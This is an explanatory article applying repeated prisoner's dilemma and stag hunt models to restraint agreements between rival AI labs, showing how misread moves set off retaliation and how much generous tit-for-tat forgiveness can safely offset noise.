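# Misread Defection and Forgiveness in AI Competition

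## The repeated game and the ways a move can be misread

Misread defection means mistaking a rival's compliance with a shared limit for a breach. Suppose two labs that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models agree not to train anything larger than their current models for a year. Six months in, one of them buys a hundred thousand AI chips. The same chips could serve a growing number of customers or train a larger model in secret. The other lab can see the order but not its purpose, and it must decide whether to keep holding back. If it wrongly concludes that the buyer is cheating and starts training a larger model itself, the buyer sees a real breach and has a reason to respond. The agreement can then fail even though neither lab set out to break it.

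The case is invented, but labs are now discussing restraint of this kind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to the paper, is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. Game theorists have long studied when restraint can last between rivals if no court can enforce it, and how much forgiveness, meaning continued cooperation after an apparent breach, such an arrangement can tolerate.

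### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

To cooperate, here, is to keep to a stated or tacit limit that both rivals would rather see kept by both than broken by both. To defect is to break it. Four payoffs describe a single round: T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, under which two players do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns at exploiting each other. The standard numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the player's own payoff first in each cell:

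| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the rival does. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

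Repetition helps because a player can make its next move depend on the rival's last one. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. Suppose the rival plays a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until it sees a defection and then defecting forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when δ is one half or more.

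The result requires a game with no known last round. If both players know which round is last, neither has a future to protect in that round, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. AI competition may well end, but not on a known date. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks, as a single event that ends the game. The weight δ therefore has to include the chance that there will be another round. If each round carries a 40 percent chance of ending the race, δ cannot exceed 0.6, however patient the players are.

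Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the rival's last observed move. Its punishment is lighter than the grim trigger's. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Tit-for-tat therefore deters this defection only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which requires δ of two thirds or more. At δ = 0.6, the grim trigger still sustains cooperation but tit-for-tat's lighter punishment does not, even if every move is read correctly.

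The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous. For *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he invited experts, mainly game theorists, to submit programs for a computer tournament of the repeated game. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score. It also won a second tournament, whose entrants knew the fourteen earlier programs. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have done much better than tit-for-tat against the programs in the first tournament.

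Tit for tat won without being able to outscore any single opponent, since it never defects alone more often than the other side does. Its average came from long runs of mutual cooperation, which gave each side 3 points a move, while programs that tried to exploit it soon ended up in mutual defection. Opponents could also recognise the rule easily, and their best reply was to cooperate. In *How to Promote Cooperation*, Axelrod set the condition that the "shadow of the future" must be long enough. The tournaments also gave each program an exact record of its opponent's past moves, which rival labs and governments do not have.

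### Three sources of error

Noise is any gap between what a player intended and what the rival believes it did. Formal models usually represent it as an error rate, ε, the chance that a rival reads a move as its opposite in a given round. This rate combines three kinds of mistakes that need different remedies.

A player can make a move it did not intend. Suppose a lab has promised to stay under a ceiling on training compute (compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), but its engineers exceed it because they added up the compute from several runs wrongly. The lab has broken its promise, but it can find the breach in its own logs, admit it and make amends before the rival reacts.

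A player can also act as it intended and have its rival misread the move. The chip purchase is such a case if the buyer wanted the chips for its customers. The buyer would find no error in its own records, so it may first learn of the misreading when the rival retaliates. To the buyer, that retaliation looks unprovoked.

The two labs can also agree on every fact and disagree about what the limit required. Suppose they pledged not to "train a larger model". One lab counts only the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text. The other also counts the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. If the first lab puts far more compute into the second stage, it will believe it has kept the pledge while its rival believes it has cheated. Satellites and inspectors can't settle the dispute, because neither lab has the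 facts wrong. The error also recurs in every round until somebody rewrites the pledge, so a game-theoretic model that treats errors as independent describes it badly.

The effect of a misleading signal also depends on who sees it. Under public monitoring, both players see the same signal of what was done, even if it is wrong. If an inspection report sent to both sides records a breach that never happened, for example, the accused lab knows what its rival has read and can expect a response. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal, as when one government relies on satellite images and another on informants. A player who retaliates then cannot be sure that the other side will recognise the move as retaliation, because the other side may not know that anything looked wrong.

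Models of AI competition make different assumptions about what firms can observe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses two. In its main version, two firms share a full public history of each other's capabilities. In an extension, each firm knows its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys a model. That information is late but accurate, whereas a firm can misread a rival's chip order as soon as it learns of it.

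### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that rivals in AI face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, which several writers dispute. The two main alternatives rank the same four payoffs differently. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone, and neither gains by deserting a partner who stays. In a deadlock, both players would rather defect together than cooperate together.

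| Game | Payoff order | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect |

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first game can turn into the second. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger. A country that stays at baseline while the other accelerates arrives first with probability x, below 0.5. If both choose the same path, each is equally likely to arrive first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, but if c is larger, mutual restraint also becomes stable.

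If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 20. With a shared cost of 10, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 70, 60, 50 and 30, a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the cost to 30 changes them to 50, 60, 30 and 10, a stag hunt. The RAND model can therefore produce either game, but its conclusion is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, with incentives continuing to favour acceleration until the rivals have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the dangers. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

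*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, presents the opposite case. Its payoffs are W for winning the race with an AI that stays under control, −W for losing to such an AI, and a large negative number D for doom, which everyone gets if the winner loses control. The chance of that loss of control is q. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building while the rival holds back is therefore better than also holding back only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once q passes W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 10 percent for a player who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent for one who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad.

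The essay replies to commentators such as Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. By the essay's arithmetic, that figure holds only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. It also notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Katja Grace similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

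The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In both models, the game depends on whether the shared danger outweighs the private gain from going first, and the camps disagree about where governments and labs now stand. Algebra cannot settle that, because the payoffs are the ones that decision-makers perceive. As a reader commented under the essay, a leader who hopes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will bring an escape from ageing may value winning far more than the examples assume.

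Public statements help only a little. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. But preferring that everyone pause rather than everyone race only shows that R is greater than P, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To rule out a prisoner's dilemma, R must also be greater than T, meaning that a lab would still hold back once it was sure the others had. Hassabis's answer bears on this, but a lab that planned to exploit a pause would have reason to give the same answer.

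In the model of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when risk is low, but when risk is high it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Rivals can also have different preferences from each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, sort competition between two states by the capability gap and the cost of losing control. They find both of the games above, a region where each state would pause regardless of the other, and a region where the leader prefers to pause while the laggard races to catch up. In that last region, a leader who judged the laggard's intentions by its own would get them wrong. The game may also depend on which limit is at issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI models on strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

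Deadlock, which gets less attention, requires more than a small danger. Both players must also gain more from racing together than from holding back together. In the LessWrong model, that happens only if the chance of doom is low and losing the race is less bad than winning it is good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used round-by-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better than two safe ones in any single round, but risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Restraint is therefore better for both once the risk passes about 13 percent, so people who disagree about the risk can also disagree about which game the players are in.

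### What a misreading does in each game

In a deadlock, both sides race whatever they see, so there is no cooperation for a misreading to damage. A side that suspects its rival of racing is correct.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on each player expecting the other to punish defection. If a player mistakes cooperation for defection, it punishes a rival that did nothing wrong, and under tit-for-tat the rival may retaliate. Ignoring apparent defections is also dangerous. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is greater than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), so the rival always has an incentive to test how much defection will go unpunished.

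A stag hunt has no such temptation, but misreadings still matter there because cooperating is the better choice only for a player who is confident enough that the rival will cooperate. In a single round, the required probability is (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), who call the game a trust dilemma, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. This puts the threshold at one in nine, so they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain restraint. That conclusion depends heavily on S. If S falls from 0 to −7 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to one half. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, which is a reason to set S very low.

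The LessWrong payoffs support the same conclusion. If a player thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at a 20 percent chance of doom, restraint is worthwhile once the player is 44 percent confident that its rival will also hold back. At a 12 percent chance, just past the crossover, the player needs to be 81 percent confident. Suppose a lab in that second position is 85 percent sure that its rival is keeping the agreement, and the rival's chip purchase lowers its confidence to 75 percent. Racing is now its best reply, even though it does not want to cheat and would have held back if it had known what the chips were for. The buyer may race first for the same reason if it guesses that its order has frightened the other lab. Once both are racing, showing that the chips went to customers is not enough to restore restraint, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium and each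 lab still needs a reason to expect the other to stop.

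## How one misreading becomes a run of retaliation

When both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use tit-for-tat, a single misreading can do lasting harm even if neither changes its view of the other. Suppose two labs, A and B, have both been keeping their agreement when B mistakes A's chip order for the start of a secret training run. From then on, each lab copies what it last saw the other do.

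| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

B sees its defection in round 2 as a fair response to round 1. A noticed nothing wrong in round 1, so it sees B's defection as unprovoked and defects in round 3. By then B has gone back to cooperating, so A's defection looks to B like a new offence. Each lab now alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3, and each believes it only defects in response to the other.

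### What a second error does

The table contains two chains of moves. A's move in round 1 determines B's move in round 2, which determines A's move in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts a separate chain in the same way. A misreading switches all the later moves in one chain from cooperation to defection, or from defection to cooperation, until another misreading occurs in that chain. The labs take turns defecting because the moves in one chain are now defections while those in the other are still cooperative.

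The next error can therefore help or hurt. If A mistakes one of B's defections for cooperation, both labs cooperate again from the next round. If B mistakes one of A's cooperative moves for a defection, both chains carry defections and each lab gets 1 in every round. One more error would then repair only one chain, returning the labs to alternation rather than full cooperation.

Let c be the chance that a move is cooperative and ε the chance that the rival misreads it. The rival cooperates in reply if it correctly reads a cooperative move or misreads a defection, so the chance of a cooperative reply is (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c). For any error rate above zero, this equals c only when c is one half. Over a long game, cooperation therefore falls to 50 percent of moves. The two chains of replies do not affect each other, so the four possible outcomes of a round become equally likely, and the average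 payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, reached the same four-way split by calculating how often each outcome follows another, for all sixteen fixed rules that depend only on the previous round. They also found that misreading a move affects tit-for-tat in exactly the same way as making the wrong move by accident. A lab that miscounts its own compute can therefore set off the same run of retaliation as one whose innocent chip order alarms a rival.

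Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels", and proposed some unconditional generosity as the remedy. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, describes Molander's central finding that two tit-for-tat players in a noisy game earn, on average, what a player who cooperates at random half the time would earn. Glynatsi tested this with computer matches of 500 rounds at various noise levels, and the scores agreed. Although both players want to cooperate and follow a fixed rule, they end up cooperating only about half the time.

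The calculation above assumes both labs move at once, but rivals often wait for each other's move before making their own. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, points out that when tit-for-tat players take turns, one accidental defection leads to a run of mutual punishment instead of alternating payoffs of 5 and 0. Each move copies the one before it, so one error turns every later move into a defection until another error reverses it. Over a long game, the players spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, for an average payoff of about 2.

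### Why rarer errors only delay the damage

An error rate of one in a thousand leads to the same long-run mix of outcomes as one in twenty, because a lower error rate postpones both the misreading that starts the retaliation and the lucky misreading that would end it. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) explain in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that players escape from a repeating cycle of moves on a time scale of one divided by the error rate, and that the long-run mix does not depend on how they began. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of every spell of cooperation and every spell of retaliation, so the proportion of time spent in each stays the same.

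If both players start by cooperating, the chance that a given move is cooperative after n rounds is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 57% | 50% |

Two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and never err get 3 in every round, but any error rate above zero, however small, keeps their long-run average well below 3. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that the formula for the long-run payoff has a singularity at exact tit-for-tat, where the result depends on the opening moves.

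Rivals in AI may not compete for many rounds, however. Suppose each round carries a 10 percent chance of ending the race, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Without errors, each player can expect 30 points in total. A 5 percent error rate lowers that to 26.8, and a 1 percent rate to 29.1, so in a short contest better information recovers most of the loss. The length of a round also matters, because the error rate applies to each judgement. Labs that judge each other every month, with the same chance of error each time as labs that do so every quarter, go through the rounds in the table three times as fast.

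### When every doubt counts against the rival

In the calculations so far, retaliation sometimes ends because a player mistakes a defection for cooperation. Now suppose the labs never make that mistake but still sometimes mistake cooperation for defection. A rival who always assumes the worst makes only the second kind of error, and the literature on the security dilemma gives psychological reasons why governments might think this way.

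A chain that has turned to defection now stays there. At a 5 percent error rate, at least one of the two labs raises a false alarm in 9.75 percent of the rounds in which both cooperate, so the first comes after about 10 rounds on average. The labs then alternate for about 20 more rounds, until a false alarm occurs in the other chain. After roughly 30 rounds in total, both labs defect permanently. Their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.5 while they alternate, and to 1 once both defect. At a 1 percent error rate, the same decline takes about 150 rounds.

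Even if A reads every move correctly and only B raises false alarms, the labs end up in permanent defection after about 59 rounds on average. This happens because A copies the defections that B's mistakes cause.

In *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Signorino (1996) studied such one-way errors in simulations meant to represent security and trade between states. Errors that made conduct look worse than it was led strategies that were easily provoked into "unsynchronized retaliations or perpetual defection", the same two outcomes as in the example. Errors that made conduct look better than it was could lead forgiving strategies out of these outcomes, but also exposed those strategies to exploitation.

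*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the long-run share of cooperative moves between two tit-for-tat players as β/(α + β), where α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of missed violations. Cooperation therefore depends on the balance between the two error rates. With both at 5 percent, half of all moves are cooperative and the average payoff is 2.25. If inspectors reduce missed violations to 1 percent but leave false alarms at 5 percent, cooperation falls to one sixth of moves and the average payoff to 1.47. If they instead reduce false alarms to 1 percent and leave missed violations at 5 percent, cooperation rises to five sixths and the payoff to 2.81.

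Better detection of cheating can therefore make matters worse between players who do not want to cheat. The calculation leaves out deliberate cheats, who would benefit from missed violations, so it gives no reason to prefer weaker detection. But a monitoring system's record at catching violations is a poor guide to whether it will prevent runs of retaliation between two retaliators.

### Grim trigger and the price of a heavier punishment

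Under the grim trigger, the first misreading leads to permanent defection, and later errors do not reverse it. At a 5 percent error rate, two grim players cooperate for about 10 rounds on average before one misreads the other's cooperation as defection. That player defects from then on, and the other follows as soon as it notices. El Seidy and colleagues analysed a closely related strategy that cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. When errors are rare, two players using it defect against each other almost all the time and get a payoff close to 1.

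El Seidy and colleagues also paired different rules. One player of this grim type is enough to lead a tit-for-tat partner into mutual defection. A player who always cooperates brings a tit-for-tat partner back to cooperation after each error, so the echo continues only when both players retaliate.

The grim trigger is still useful in a race with a 40 percent chance of ending each round, where tit-for-tat is too mild to deter cheating. Such a race lasts only 2.5 rounds on average, and at a 5 percent error rate, about four in five would end before anybody misread a cooperative move. The grim trigger is therefore least dangerous in short races, where players are also most likely to need it. In a long rivalry, it gives up many rounds of possible cooperation to punish a breach that may never have happened.

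### Do players really behave this way?

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament like Axelrod's but with noise. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective.

People respond to noise in a similar way. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced cooperation when a participant's partner followed strict tit-for-tat. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful players did not retaliate for the first defection. Yet in *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) report that participants in that experiment largely used strategies from the tit-for-tat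 family, even though these are not equilibrium strategies.

Strict tit-for-tat is a poor choice after an error if players are patient enough. Suppose A has just seen B defect. If A retaliates and both keep to tit-for-tat, A's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) if no further errors occur. If A forgives the defection, both return to cooperation and A gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ). Forgiving is better whenever δ is above two thirds. Players need at least that much patience for tit-for-tat to deter a one-off defection. Players with more than this minimum would therefore do better to break the rule once an error has set off the echo, if they could recognise it as an echo.

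Noise can sometimes help cooperation. In *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bendor (1993) accepts that errors of inference can start vendettas between strategies that never defect first but are easy to provoke, and finds that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. But noise helped some of the strategies that never defect first, and could help cooperation emerge among players who did not start out cooperative. For example, two tit-for-tat players stuck in mutual defection would each get 1 point a round forever without errors, but errors in both directions would raise their long-run average to 2.25. Noise can therefore hurt labs that are cooperating now, but in this model labs already racing may have no way out unless one occasionally misreads the other's defection as cooperation.

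### Echo and escalation

In all these models a player can only cooperate or defect, so no reply can be larger than the move that provoked it. Real breaches vary in size. A lab that thinks its rival has slightly exceeded a compute ceiling can respond by exceeding it slightly or by a very large amount. Retaliation echoes if each reply matches the last and escalates if each reply is larger.

Suppose B wrongly believes that A has exceeded the ceiling by 10 units of compute. Each side then responds to the other's latest excess. The table shows what happens if each response is a fifth smaller than the excess that prompted it, equal to it or a fifth larger.

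| Size of each reply | First reply | Fifth reply | Tenth reply | Total of ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the last excess | 8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 120% | 12 | 24.9 | 61.9 | 312 |

Over-matching by a fifth triples the total excess over ten replies compared with exact matching, and the replies keep growing after that. The same series results if both labs mean only to match each other but overestimate every excess by 20 percent. The replies also grow if only one side overshoots. If B answers with 120 percent and A with exactly 100 percent, the tenth reply is still about 25 units. The replies shrink over time only if the product of the two percentages is less than 100 percent.

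Escalation also makes retaliation harder to end the longer it lasts. To end an echo, one lab has to leave a single breach unanswered, and that breach is no larger in the hundredth round than in the second. In the escalating case, a lab that stops after the first reply has to let 12 units pass, but one that waits until the tenth has to let 62 pass, and by then it has seen its rival break the ceiling five times.

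## Generous tit-for-tat: how much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat works like tit-for-tat, except that after an observed defection it cooperates with a fixed probability g. The rule is plain tit-for-tat at g = 0 and unconditional cooperation at g = 1, where a rival can defect in every round and collect 5 points each time. Above some value of g between 0 and 1, a rival scores more by defecting than by cooperating.

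In 1985 Molander concluded that a player could add some generosity to tit-for-tat without risking exploitation, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the idea widely known in 1992. The classical ceiling on g, which theorists credit to both papers, is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1/2. The ceiling is the smaller of the two, so a player can safely overlook up to one apparent defection in three.

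### What each limit prevents

The first term covers a rival that defects once and then cooperates again. The rival gains T − R, or 2 points, in the round in which it defects. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, in which case the rival loses R − S, or 3 points. The expected loss of 3(1 − g) exceeds the gain only if g is below 1/3. A rival that repeats this pattern defects in every other round.

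The second term concerns a rival that never cooperates. Such a rival gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4g. If g is above 1/2, this average exceeds the 3 points an honest rival earns.

| g | Rival alternates between defecting and cooperating | Rival always defects | Rival always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 3 |
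| 1/3 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3 |

Generous tit-for-tat responds only to the last move it saw, so a rival can't earn more in the long run with a more complex plan than with the best of these three. With the standard payoffs, the rival that defects occasionally sets the tighter limit on forgiveness.

A player should set g slightly below the ceiling of 1/3. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin 2012) describes two classes of strategy. Against the weaker class, no rival can earn more than R. The stronger class, which Akin calls "good", meets that condition and a second one: if a rival earns R, the other player must earn R too. At exactly g = 1/3, generous tit-for-tat meets only the first condition. A rival that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 3, the same as one that always cooperates, but the generous player's average falls to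 2.17. At g = 0.3 the alternating rival averages 2.95, so it has a reason to stop alternating.

These figures assume that players value future rounds as much as the present one. If they weight the next round by δ, the first limit falls to 1 − (2/3)/δ. In a race with a 10 percent chance of ending each round, δ is at most 0.9, so g can be at most 0.26. At δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which strict tit-for-tat deters cheating, the limit is zero. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derive a similar minimum chance of another round for a different family of generous strategies, which fix a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

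### What forgiveness recovers

Suppose two tit-for-tat players with a 5 percent error rate both switch to generous tit-for-tat. A player now cooperates either because the rival's last move looked cooperative or because it forgave a move that did not. Let c be the long-run share of cooperative moves and s = (1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c) the chance that a move looks cooperative. Then c = s + g(1 − s), which gives

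c = [g + (1 − g)ε] / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2ε)]

With g = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.367/0.4, or about 92 percent. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.91.

Errors do less damage under generous tit-for-tat because runs of retaliation die out. A player who misreads cooperation as defection retaliates two times in three, and each defection provokes another with the same probability. If no further errors occur, one misreading causes two defections on average.

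| g | Cooperative moves | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 2.71 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 2.84 |
| 1/3 | 92% | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.95 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers about three-fifths of the points that tit-for-tat players lose to noise, and forgiving one in five recovers more than three-quarters. A player unsure of the exact ceiling on forgiveness can therefore stay well below it and still recover most of those points. According to Van Lange and colleagues, Axelrod suggested a version of tit-for-tat that forgives 10 percent of the time.

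Nowak and Sigmund reached a similar figure by simulating competition among many strategies. They began with a hundred strategies in equal shares and let the ones that scored well spread. At first the strategy closest to permanent defection seemed likely to eliminate the rest. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then took over, and after a much longer period generous tit-for-tat replaced it. As Discover magazine explained, the generous strategy could not have won without the strict retaliators that came before it. They reduced the number of defectors, who would have exploited a generous strategy had it been common from the start. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) argues that still more generosity can succeed in a spatial version of the game.

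### Why noise lowers the ceiling

The classical ceiling assumes that the generous player sees every defection. With errors, it sometimes misses a real one and sometimes punishes an honest rival, so the rival's own choice has less effect on how it fares in the next round. After cooperation, the rival meets cooperation with probability 1 − ε(1 − g). After defection, the probability is g + ε(1 − g). The difference between them, (1 − 2ε)(1 − g), is all that deters a cheater. Deterrence therefore requires roughly

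(1 − 2ε)(1 − g) ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

At a 5 percent error rate, 0.9(1 − g) must be at least two-thirds, so g can be at most about 0.26. At an error rate of one in six, g must be zero, which allows no generosity.

Comparing a rival's payoffs directly confirms the result. At the classical ceiling of g = 1/3 and a 5 percent error rate, a rival that always cooperates averages 2.90 and one that alternates averages 2.98, so that ceiling is no longer safe. At g = 0.26, always cooperating scores higher again, with 2.89 against 2.87. The rough formula is slightly too strict because it assumes that a cheater always catches the other player cooperating and gains 2 points. Sometimes the other player is already defecting because of an earlier misreading, and the cheater gains only 1 point. With the standard payoffs, the exact ceiling is (1 − 5ε)/(3 − 5ε), which is 0.27 at a 5 percent error rate and reaches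 zero at 20 percent.

| Error rate | Rough ceiling on g | Exact ceiling on g | Cooperation at the rough ceiling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 98% | 2.98 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 89% | 2.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 57% | 2.39 |

Noise thus makes forgiveness both more necessary and less safe. The table shows how quickly the trade-off that Bendor found can worsen. At a 5 percent error rate the conflict is mild, since reducing g from 1/3 to 0.26 lowers each player's score by only 0.03 points a round. At 15 percent, the amount of forgiveness that is safe by the rough formula hardly improves on strict tit-for-tat.

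A short time horizon further lowers the ceiling on forgiveness. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round and an error rate of 5 percent, the left side of the rough formula gains another factor of 0.9 and the ceiling falls to 0.18. To forgive each other more without inviting cheating, two labs would have to make the race last longer, read each other more accurately or change the payoffs.

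### Leniency and forgiveness

"Forgiveness" can refer to two behaviors that Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish. Leniency means waiting until the rival has defected more than once before punishing. Forgiveness, in their narrower sense, means returning to cooperation after punishing. Generous tit-for-tat combines them, because g applies both to a first defection and to defections during a feud.

Tit-for-two-tats is a lenient rule that defects only after seeing two defections in a row. At a 5 percent error rate, a player watching an honest rival sees two false alarms in a row about once every 420 rounds, compared with one false alarm every 20 rounds. The defection that follows usually does no further harm, because a rival using the same rule ignores a single defection. But a rival that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers punishment. It averages 4 points a round, while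 the lenient player averages 1.5.

A strategy can also punish at once and still be quick to forgive. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied 26 simple strategies in a game whose players take turns. In one version, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3, each player moved 100 times, and 5 percent of moves went wrong. The strategy they call Forgiver answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again even if the rival is still defecting. Two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, out of a possible 200 without errors, while two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 each.

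Forgiver is easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. A permanent defector earned 148.4 points against it, compared with 24.8 against tit-for-tat. That was still less than the 174.8 that Forgivers earn when playing each other, so permanent defection could not spread among them. Zagorsky and colleagues also show that errors weaken this protection. In an endless game with error rate ε, Forgiver resists permanent defectors only if the benefit of cooperation is more than (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε) times its cost. The required ratio is 2 without errors, 2.3 at a 5 percent error rate and 3.6 at 20 percent. The model differs from generous tit-for-tat in its timing and form of forgiveness, but in both cases errors reduce how much a strategy can safely forgive.

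### How people respond to generosity

Generous programs succeeded in Bendor and colleagues' noisy tournament, but this may have depended on which programs took part, and people might exploit generosity more than those programs did. Van Lange and colleagues therefore tested generosity on human participants, using a game in which players could cooperate to varying degrees.

In each of 53 rounds, a participant held ten coins and chose how many to give to a partner. Each coin was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The partner was in fact a computer program, which began by giving six coins. One version then returned what it had last received, and the other returned one coin more. In the noisy conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight rounds, affecting the participant's gifts, the partner's or both. Participants knew this could happen, but the recipient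 did not learn when a gift had been reduced. The analysis covered 184 people.

| Average number of coins participants meant to give | Partner matches | Partner adds one coin |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| Noise in both players' gifts | 5.15 | 6.81 |
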